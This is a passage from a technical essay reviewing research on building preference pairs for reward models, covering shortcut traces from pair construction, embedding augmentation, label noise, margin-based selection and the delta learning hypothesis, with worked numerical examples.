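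However, this ranking makes it hard to tell whether a reward model has learned correctness or format. Suppose the pairs are split equally among the three possible pairings of the groups. A reward model that only checks format ranks two of the three types of pair correctly and ties on the other. If a coin toss settles the ties, its accuracy is 83%. A reward model that only checks correctness also ties on one type, so it has the same accuracy. Adding pairs in which a correct answer in the wrong format is preferred to a wrong answer in the right format would distinguish the two models.

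Both developers also had people edit responses to improve them. Meta let annotators correct inaccuracies in the responses they chose, and ByteDance had annotators pick a response that needed little editing and improve it. In those pairs, the edited response is the better one. Mixing them with pairs that contain planted errors might stop a reward model from learning that edited text is always worse, unless human corrections look different from a language model's mistakes.

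Another option is to ask a model to write an entire bad answer. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues tried this as an alternative to using good answers to slightly different questions. A judge trained on the deliberately bad answers scored 80.7 on RewardBench, up from 75.4 before training. So it learned something that transferred to pairs made in other ways, even though a model that writes badly on purpose may make different mistakes from one that is trying to help.

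Using a good answer to a different question as the rejected response avoids this problem, but the reward model can then learn to check only whether an answer addresses the prompt. It can still miss mistakes in answers that do.

### Changing embeddings instead of text

A construction method that produces no text can't leave a trace in the wording. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) describes one such method, LENS, which works with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces when it reads a prompt and a response. A small network learns to turn each embedding into a reward, and LENS makes more training pairs for this network by slightly changing the embeddings of existing pairs.

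LENS first trains a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each embedding into a region of a 16-dimensional space, and its decoder turns a point in that space back into an embedding. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the regions for chosen and rejected responses apart. LENS then adds random noise to the compressed version of a response, keeps the most plausible variants and decodes them. Each variant has the same chosen or rejected label as the original response.

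Moving a response too far could make it worse than the response it is supposed to beat. Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the margin can shrink. Let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be the original embeddings, $\hat{e}^+$ and $\hat{e}^-$ their variants, and $r^*$ the best reward that the small network could learn from unlimited original pairs. With high probability,

$$r^*(\hat{e}^+) - r^*(\hat{e}^-) \;\geq\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - O\left(\sigma\sqrt{d}\right) - O(\epsilon)$$

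Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the compressed space, and $\epsilon$ is the largest reconstruction error. The $O$ notation omits constants that depend on the networks.

With a noise variance of 0.01 and 16 dimensions, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the constants are 1 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, a pair's margin can shrink by at most 0.5. A pair with a margin of 2 keeps a margin of at least 1.5, so its label remains correct. A pair with a margin of 0.3 could end up at −0.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its label. The guarantee is therefore weakest for pairs with small margins, which are the hardest to rank.

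The guarantee is also relative to $r^*$, not to true quality. If the original pairs teach the network to prefer answers that begin with "Great question!", then $r^*$ has that preference and the theorem guarantees that the new pairs preserve it. The theorem also covers only variants of two responses that were already a pair, while the formula for the enlarged dataset, as written, allows any chosen embedding to be paired with any rejected one, including one from another prompt.

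Tao and colleagues tested LENS with 1,000 original pairs from each of two human-labelled datasets. They expanded each set up to eightfold, trained a reward model on it, and used that model to pick the best of 16 responses to each test prompt. The table shows the average score that a separate gold reward model gave the selected responses. For the text pairs, a language model wrote new responses and an existing reward model ranked them.

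| Training data | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, small network | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| With text pairs, small network | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| With text pairs, whole language model fine-tuned | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| With noise added directly to embeddings, small network | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| With LENS pairs, small network | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS pairs helped the same small network more than text pairs did, and took 0.2 hours to generate instead of 3.6. LENS collects no new judgements, so the gain can't come from new information about what people prefer. It probably comes from training the network to keep the same preference when a response changes slightly. The shape of the changes matters, since noise added directly to the embeddings barely helped.

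Even without text, the construction can become too easy to recognise. Tao and colleagues varied the strength of the training term that pushes chosen and rejected responses apart. A weight of 0.1 gave better results than none, but weights of 0.5 and 1.0 made the reward model worse. They suggest that the reward model learned little from the strongly separated pairs because they were trivial to tell apart. An intermediate amount of noise also worked best. At four times the original size, a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1.

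### Taking the two responses from different models

Perhaps the easiest construction is to take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested what this does to safety. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the policy itself as a reward model. A response's implied score is

$$s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

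where $\pi$ is the policy during training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training, and this $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. A response that has become more likely has a positive score. DPO puts these scores into the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so it can learn the same shortcuts as an ordinary reward model. But the experiment measures the policy's behaviour, not how a separate reward model ranks responses.

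The study used six language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the same 10,000 safety prompts throughout. Some datasets paired a response from the model being trained with one from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the human-chosen responses in an existing dataset, and always marked the outside response as better. Others collected several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. These responses came from the model being trained, from six models of similar size, or from all 11 models in the study, including GPT-4o.

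The researchers gave each trained policy 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the responses were. The table shows the share of successful attacks, averaged over the six policies. The second measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrases.

| Training pairs | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over own response | 57% | 86% |
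| GPT-4o over own response | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model over own response | 55% | 85% |
| Six similar models, ranked by reward model | 28% | 63% |
| All 11 models, ranked by reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Own responses, ranked by reward model | 14% | 54% |

Always preferring the outside response gave the worst results by both measures. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. When both responses came from the model being trained, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. *More is Less* concludes that policies trained on the easily separated pairs learned superficial differences between the sources instead of safety.

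This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the labelling method changed too. A reward model compared the responses in the self-generated pairs, but nothing checked which response was safer in the strong-and-weak pairs. Suppose GPT-4o and the model being trained both refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The two responses are equally safe, but DPO still makes the model's own refusal less likely relative to GPT-4o's. Training on many such pairs could weaken the model's refusals even if it never learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

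The table also casts doubt on the paper's broader conclusion that a model's own responses make the safest training data. They do by GPT-4o's ratings, but by the phrase measure the mixture of 11 models had a lower average and did at least as well for each of the six policies. Neither measure is clearly right, because a response can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Both indicate, however, that the outside response shouldn't be preferred automatically.

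Wang and colleagues looked for the shortcut by removing one difference at a time from one of the worst cases, in which human-chosen responses were paired with a model's own.

| Change to the pairs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match average lengths | 49% |
| Remove formatting artifacts | 60% |
| Keep only pairs with equal relevance ratings | 53% |

None of the changes fixed the problem. With 100 requests, differences of 2 points could easily be chance, and even the 9-point increase is inconclusive. The experiment also didn't remove all three differences at once, so the policy could have switched to another difference. Individual pairs can still differ in length when the average lengths match, and removing bullet points doesn't change a model's vocabulary or sentence rhythm.

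High separability doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. If every chosen answer were correct and every rejected one were obviously wrong, a classifier could separate them perfectly by judging quality. Across datasets, the safest policies came from pairs with moderate separability. *More is Less* suggests that very low separability can mean that the labels are inconsistent or the responses hardly differ in safety.

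The datasets led to nearly identical average scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense, but these averages can hide opposite changes on individual tests. For one Mistral model, training on GPT-4o's responses instead of the original pairs raised the score on a truthfulness test from 0.39 to 0.50 and lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 0.47 to 0.37. The overall average moved only from 0.51 to 0.50.

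### Traces in human data

Human-labelled pairs can contain the same clues about authorship, because people can prefer one model's style to another's. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what reward models learn from such pairs by measuring how much the prediction for each pair depends on having trained on that pair.

They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability the model gave to the correct order when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it wasn't. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 has a value of 0.02, so training on it made little difference. A pair with averages of 0.90 and 0.40 has a value of 0.50, so the model learned the label but wouldn't have predicted it from the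 other pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues then described each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added information about the users and models. They trained another network to predict memorisation from the differences between the responses, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, model identity was the strongest predictor. The reward model favoured responses from models that people liked, and did much worse on held-out pairs in which a generally preferred model lost. Training on those pairs reduced the problem, which suggests that the reward model memorised them as exceptions to its rule. PRISM contains such exceptions because people sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, but there are none if a developer always marks the strong model's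 answer as better.

All the responses in the second dataset, Community, came from one model, so model identity couldn't be a clue. Information about the users was one of the strongest predictors in this dataset. Memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and the others, and interpreted the result as memorisation of how the dataset was collected.

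This trace differs in kind from a planted error. The same user wrote the prompt and judged both responses, so knowing the recruitment wave doesn't by itself reveal which response won. The reward model would have to recognise something about the prompts and combine it with what those users tended to prefer. The group's preferences may also have been harder to predict from other users' choices, which would raise the measure even if the reward model couldn't identify the group.

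The reward model showed clearer patterns for length and compliance. It tended to predict that people would choose longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. It had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal or a brief answer, sometimes a single word. So a reward model can default to a rule that fits most of its training data when it judges new pairs, even if it has memorised the exceptions.

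Memorisation was also higher for pairs with a large difference in user ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would do the opposite, predicting the easy cases from general rules and memorising the difficult ones. In PRISM, part of this effect could come from the training objective, which used the differences in user ratings. But the same pattern appeared in Community, where the objective didn't include them.

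These results are associations. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community. Only five models had been trained without any given pair, so the estimates are noisy. A smaller run with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test AI-labelled pairs, where a judge's biases could strengthen or weaken these patterns.

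### Tests that separate quality from construction

A developer can test which rule a reward model uses by having it score an answer that was edited but is still correct. Held-out pairs from the same construction can't show this. Suppose the correct answer about the taxi scores 2.0 and the copy with a planted error scores 0.5. The developer asks the same editor to reword the correct answer without making it wrong. If the reworded answer also scores about 2.0, the reward model is responding to the error. If it scores 0.9, then 1.1 points of the original 1.5-point difference came from the editing and only 0.4 from the error.

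In a matching test, the developer samples several unedited answers from one model, checks them against the image, and tests whether the reward model scores the correct ones above the wrong ones. Recognising edited text doesn't help the reward model with these pairs. For image questions, it is also worth removing the image and scoring the constructed pairs again. If accuracy stays high, the reward model must be using clues in the text.

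When pairs are built from a strong model and a weak one, a developer can test the reward model on questions that only the weak model answered correctly. A reward model that has learned quality will favour the weak model's answer, while one that has learned authorship will favour the strong model's. Such cases may be rare, but a developer can look for them among questions with known answers. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, applies the same principle to style by restyling wrong answers and checking whether the correct ones still score higher.

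Existing human ratings can help with qualities that are hard to edit separately. In HelpSteer2, people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A researcher could select pairs that differ by at least 2 points in correctness and at most 1 point in each of the other ratings. This won't isolate correctness completely, because small differences in the other ratings remain and the raters may have missed some features. But it can reveal whether a reward model that seems to judge correctness is mostly responding to length.

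Mixed pairs are less informative for this purpose. If people chose the friendlier answer in most pairs, even a score that measures correctness perfectly will disagree with their labels. A classifier that predicts a label from a reward model's internal activations may also rely on a shortcut, as Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe partly did.

### Removing the trace

A trace is best removed while the pair is being made, as telltale comments were in RightDiff's planted-bug dataset. A developer who plants errors can also have the same editor rephrase the correct answer, so that both responses have been edited. If the responses come from different models, the preferred one should not always come from the same model. In the safety experiment, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when GPT-4o's response was always preferred and 22% when responses from all 11 models were ranked, although better labels may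 explain some of the improvement.

If the pairs already exist, a developer who knows the shortcut can reweight them. In the earlier example, only the chosen response opens with "Great question!" in 81% of pairs, and only the rejected response does in 1%. Counting each pair in the second group 81 times gives the two groups equal total weight. The opening then has no effect on the ideal score, which puts correct answers ahead of wrong ones by 0.85, the same as if both generators had used the opening equally often.

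Reweighting relies heavily on a few pairs. In a dataset of 10,000, the 100 pairs that contradict the shortcut count as much as the 8,100 that follow it. If 10 of the 100 are mislabeled, those errors count as much as 810 pairs that follow the shortcut. Reweighting also can't help with the famous-city dataset, because no pair there contradicts the shortcut.

Ties can supply the missing evidence. A developer could add "Great question!" to a copy of an answer and label the two versions equally good. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, so it is lowest when the scores are equal. Suppose there are 82 pairs in which both answers are equally correct and only one has the opening. If the answer with the opening wins 81 of them, its score lead is log 81 = 4.39. Each tie counts as half a win for each side, so adding 82 ties changes the totals to 122 and 42 and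 reduces the lead to 1.07. Adding 820 ties instead reduces it to 0.18.

Ties shrink the shortcut's effect without quite removing it, and they don't require any pairs that contradict it. However, the two responses in a tie must be equally good. This is easy to arrange when the shortcut is an opening phrase but much harder when it is authorship, because a developer who has GPT-4o rewrite a weaker model's answer in GPT-4o's style may also get a better answer. Labelling that pair as a tie would then teach the reward model to ignore a real improvement.

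## Which pairs carry a signal that survives training?

A developer who has dealt with the known shortcuts still has to decide how many pairs to collect, how many wrong labels to tolerate, and whether pairs with a clear winner make better training data than pairs close in quality. To address these questions, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed three measures of preference datasets. Effective sample size is how much of a dataset a reward model needs to perform nearly as well as it would with the full set. Noise invariance is how much accuracy remains after researchers reverse some of the labels. Information content is how much the two responses in a pair differ.

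They applied the measures to four public datasets: Anthropic's human-labelled HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, the GPT-4-scored UltraFeedback, and the safety-focused SafeRLHF. Their reward models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

### The number of pairs

Shen and colleagues estimated effective sample size by training reward models on subsets of each dataset and comparing their held-out accuracy with that of a model trained on every pair. On HH-RLHF, models reached 95% of the full-dataset accuracy with 10 to 25% of the pairs, depending on the model. On SafeRLHF, they needed at least half the pairs to reach 95%.

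These percentages are easy to misread because guessing alone achieves much of a model's final accuracy. If the final accuracy is 65%, guessing achieves 77% of it, and 95% of it is about 62%. The result also depends on the size of the dataset. Half of SafeRLHF's 30,000 pairs is 15,000, and 10% of HH-RLHF's 140,000 pairs is 14,000, so a model may need a similar number of pairs from each. Shen and colleagues don't think size explains the difference, because accuracy levelled off sooner on the Arena dataset, which is about as small as SafeRLHF.

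Extra pairs helped even less on RewardBench, a test of transfer, where larger training sets often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. The pairs' subject matter mattered more than their number. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every training-set size, and 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF on safety.

### Wrong labels

Shen and colleagues measured noise invariance by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of the highest held-out accuracy that remained after they swapped 30% of the pairs.

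| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, which is fairer for UltraFeedback and Arena but overstated for HH-RLHF. If the plain Llama 2 model was 65% accurate on HH-RLHF before the swaps, keeping 78.9% of that accuracy would leave it at 51%, hardly better than guessing. The chat version did much better, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

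The Bradley-Terry model explains why random errors do so little damage. Suppose a response wins a comparison with probability $q$, and someone then reverses each label with probability $p$. The response now wins with probability

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $p$ is below one half, $q'$ is on the same side of 50% as $q$. If Canberra originally beats Sydney 95% of the time, it still wins 68% of the time after 30% of the labels are flipped. Its ideal lead shrinks from 2.94 points to 0.75, but Canberra still ranks higher.

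However, the smaller lead is harder to detect. The number of labels needed to tell a small lead from a tie grows roughly as $1/(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of wrong labels. A dataset needs 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are wrong, about 6 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%. A reward model can therefore tolerate a lot of random error if the dataset has many more pairs than it needs. This fits the experiments, where accuracy held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. But spare pairs don't fully explain the results, because three of the four models lost more accuracy with HH-RLHF than with SafeRLHF, even though HH-RLHF had plenty of pairs to spare by the effective-sample-size measure.

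As the noise increased, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. They reached 0.5 at the lowest noise levels on HH-RLHF and Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with.

The noise also improved calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback, the average calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were reversed. The reward model had been overconfident, and the noisy labels made it less so without teaching it more about quality. Even a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5, and so can't distinguish better responses from worse ones, would have no calibration error.

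These errors were all random, but an AI judge's mistakes may all follow the same bias, so the experiment gives no reason to accept a judge with a 30% error rate.

### Similar responses

To measure information content, Shen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each response into an embedding, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two embeddings in a pair. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. They called pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and trained reward models on them and, for comparison, on random samples of the same size.

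The dissimilar pairs often improved held-out accuracy for the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. Shen and colleagues suggest that the embedding model, with at most 33 million parameters, may be too crude to predict what a much larger reward model can learn from.

Similarity also doesn't distinguish pairs with a clear winner from ties. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the same sentence with "Sydney" are nearly identical as text, but only the first is correct. Two paraphrases of a correct answer are also nearly identical, and neither is better. Discarding pairs with similar responses would remove both kinds, including the carefully edited pairs that best isolate one quality.

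### The case for large margins

Studies that select pairs by the size of the quality difference have reached opposite conclusions about which pairs to keep. In theory, a large true difference makes a pair easier to rank correctly.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, favour large margins. They start from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If 70% of annotators would choose Canberra, the loss should give Canberra a weight of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, but a single label gives them 1 and 0. With $p$ for the probability that the chosen response wins, they calculate the mean squared gap between these two losses as

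$$\text{MSE} = \left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\right] \; \mathbb{E}\left[(s_c - s_r)^2\right]$$

The first factor is small when the chosen responses are very likely to win and their probabilities of winning vary little between pairs. This is the reason for the advice to train on large, consistent differences.

For one pair, the gap between the losses is $(1-p)(s_c - s_r)$. The formula averages the two factors separately, which is valid only if they are uncorrelated, but in the Bradley-Terry model the score difference determines $p$. If we average their product instead, a pair with equal scores contributes no error, because either label gives the same loss. The error peaks at a score difference of about 1.3 points and shrinks on both sides. This is a reason to prefer large margins over moderate ones, but not a reason to avoid ties.

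The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to calculate each training pair's preference difference, $|s_1 - s_2|$. They kept the pairs with the largest differences, trained a new reward model on them, and used that model to train a policy. GPT-4 then compared the policy's responses with the human-chosen ones. The table shows the best win rate for each way of selecting pairs.

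| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences | Share kept by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Picking the best subset size after seeing the results inflates the win rates somewhat, but the pairs with large differences beat random subsets at nearly every size. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

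One likely reason is that the pairs the first reward model couldn't separate had unreliable labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half and agreed with 83% of the human labels. Among the 20% with the smallest differences, it was that consistent on fewer than 40%.

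The new reward models, though, were no more accurate than those trained on random subsets. They improved only in "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the chosen response, which a model can raise simply by becoming more confident. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and always gives the response it ranks higher a probability of 0.6, so its calibrated accuracy is 54%. If it gave those same responses 0.9, its calibrated accuracy would rise to 66%, but its information per pair would fall from 0.09 bits to −0.10.

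### The case for small margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs that a model finds hardest. They use the score implied by DPO, which is higher for responses that training has made more likely. The gap for a pair is

$$\Delta r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

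Here $\pi$ is an existing chatbot that has been through preference training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before that training. A different model will learn from the selected pairs. Qi and colleagues sort the dataset by $\Delta r$ and keep the lowest 10%.

Qi and colleagues justify selecting pairs with small gaps by the size of the training step, which is larger when the gap is small than when it is large. By the same reasoning, the step is larger still when the gap is negative, meaning that the existing chatbot's implied scores contradict the label. Qi and colleagues set negative gaps aside in their theory as undesirable, but their method selects those pairs first because it sorts by signed value.

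The table gives overall RewardBench scores for 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on the selected pairs. SDPO is an earlier selection method that favours large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty.

| Dataset | Labels | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Human | 70.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues | Human | 71.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 | – |
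| Skywork | Synthetic | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| RLHFlow | Synthetic | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

Pairs with the smallest gaps beat a random 10% on every dataset, but they beat the full dataset only on SHP. The paper reports that its method surpasses the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but I count 11 of 20 scores in its main reward-model results, including the totals. The largest loss was on Skywork's reasoning section, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the smallest-gap pairs. A random 10% reached only 63.4%, so most of that drop probably came from having fewer pairs.

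Pairs with small gaps looked better when Qi and colleagues trained policies with DPO. The 10% of pairs selected for their small gaps beat the full dataset on seven of eight win rates. On Skywork, a random 10% also beat the full dataset, which suggests that some of the benefit came from training on less data.

If most of the pairs with negative gaps were mislabelled, they would probably have done worse than random pairs. They didn't, so many of the selected labels were probably right. The paper doesn't report how many of the gaps were negative.

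### Combining the two

A pair can have a large margin by one measure and a small one by another. Suppose a reliable reward model puts Canberra far ahead of Sydney, but the policy is equally likely to write either. The pair is easy for the reward model and new to the policy, which makes it good training data. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, build a measure around such cases:

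$$M_{AP} = |r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)| - |\hat{r}(x, y_c) - \hat{r}(x, y_r)|$$

The explicit score $r$ comes from a reward model. The implicit score $\hat{r}$ comes from the policy before training and equals $\beta$ times the response's log-probability divided by its length. If the reward model's margin is 5 and the policy's is 0.5, the pair's score is 4.5. If both margins are 5, or both are 0.5, the score is 0, because the policy already separates the responses as much as the reward model does.

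The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scores an incorrect answer 6.2 points higher than the correct one, while the policy scores the correct one 5.5 points higher. Without the absolute values, the pair's score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the mislabelled pair would look very valuable. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, a correctly labelled pair gets the same low score if the policy scores the wrong answer much higher, even though the policy would have much to learn from that pair.

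Huang and colleagues tested the measure on pairs sampled from chatbots and labelled by a reward model. Policies trained on the top 40%, about 24,000 pairs, had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, than policies trained on a random 40%. The gain was 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. Selecting only by a large explicit margin or only by a small implicit one also beat random selection, but by less. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, which sets the balance between the two margins.

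### Is the conflict real?

Much of it comes from calling different things a margin.

| Study | Whose margin | Pairs kept | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A model trained on the same pairs | Largest 40–60% at best | Reward models and policies |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate chatbot, already trained on preferences | Smallest 10%, negative ones first | Reward models and policies |
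| Huang and colleagues | A reward model's minus the policy's own | Largest 40% | Policies |

If a model still can't separate the two responses after training on the pair, the label may well be noise. If a model that hasn't trained on the pair can't separate them, the pair may just be hard. If the policy can't separate them but a good reward model can, the policy has something to learn. A pair can therefore have a large margin by the labeller's measure and a small one by the learner's.

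This explanation doesn't account for all of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues also selected pairs by the difference in DPO implied score, kept the 60% with the largest differences, and trained a policy with DPO. Its win rate was 73.6%, compared with 66.8% for all pairs. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of score, kept the 10% with the smallest differences, and also got better policies. On Anthropic's dialogues, Lin and colleagues' reward models trained on the smallest differences were worse than guessing, while Qi and colleagues' scored 70.5 on RewardBench. The two studies used different selecting models, subset sizes and tests, and we can't tell which of these explains the conflicting results. To find out, researchers would need to apply both selection rules to the same pairs and train the same model on each subset.

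Until then, I'd trust pairs with large margins more when labels are noisy, and pairs with small margins more when somebody has checked the labels. Neither rule guards against shortcuts. A pair can have a large margin because the reward model recognises its author. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models memorise high-margin pairs most.

### Two weak responses

Selecting pairs by margin doesn't settle whether the chosen response has to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it often doesn't. If one weak response is better than another in some informative way, a model that already writes better responses than either can learn from the difference.

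The first test measured the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 on average. Copies of it were trained either with DPO or to imitate the chosen response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
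| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings than before. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two taught it to add headings but not when to stop. It turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in its training data had more than three.

In their main experiment, which used ordinary prompts, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Its developers had made their preference pairs with large models and scored the responses with GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's response as better. Over 11 benchmarks, the starting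 model averaged 57.2 and the larger Qwen model 57.5. Training on the Qwen pairs raised the starting model's average to 63.4, while training on the original pairs raised it to 63.0.

Labels based on model size were noisy, since they matched GPT-4o's choice in only 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, so the labels that differed from GPT-4o's did no visible harm.

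Geng and colleagues then repeated the experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Policies improved as the difference in average quality grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when it was much worse than the starting model could write. However, preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than it was before training. In both cases, training had lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good answers.

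They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. A student with weights $\theta$ learns to prefer the label $y_c$ from one teacher to the label $y_r$ from a weaker one. Each label is 0 or 1. For an input $x$, the training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

If the teachers agree, the student does not change. If they disagree, exactly one is right, more often the stronger one. Suppose the teachers are right 60% and 53% of the time and their errors are independent. The stronger one is then right in about 57% of disagreements, so the average training step moves the student partly towards the truth, even if the student is already right 70% of the time.

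The steps also contain the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the student's errors, so a short period of training helps. In this example, training can raise the student from 70% to about 70.3% at best, and a student that never stopped training would fall to about 55%. The theorem shows that improvement is possible, but it doesn't predict gains as large as those in the Qwen experiment.

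None of these experiments trained a separate reward model, so they don't show how well one trained on the Qwen pairs would judge responses. The ideal score for those pairs would measure the evidence that the larger model wrote a response, and it might rank other models' answers badly. The benchmark gains show that this evidence was related closely enough to ability that training on the pairs improved a policy.

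### How strong a preference is

A binary label gives slight and strong preferences the same weight. *ResponseRank* recovers some of the information about preference strength from clues such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some annotators may be slower than others on every pair, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. It also uses only the order of those times, which limits the effect of an unusually long one, such as when an annotator takes a break.

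Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of 0 at the end. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the score differences in two pairs and the first preference was stronger, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

Suppose an annotator takes one second to choose Canberra over Vienna and three seconds to choose it over Sydney, and the faster choice is treated as the stronger preference. Under the new loss, a reward model that scores Canberra 2 points above Vienna and 1 point above Sydney has a loss of 0.72. If the two margins are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the new loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix pairs with and without a measure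 of strength.

In simulations with known scores and artificial response times, *ResponseRank* needed 61 to 83% as much data as ordinary training to match its performance. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the information they carried about preference strength. The paper also reports better sample efficiency for simulated control tasks and for language models, where it used annotator agreement to indicate preference strength.

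AI judges don't hesitate as people do, so a developer could instead measure how evenly a judge's repeated votes split on each pair, and rank the pairs separately for each judge and subject. This ranking would still reflect the judge's biases. If a judge votes most consistently when confident prose leads it to pick the worse response, ranking by consistency would reinforce that error.

### Where the studies agree

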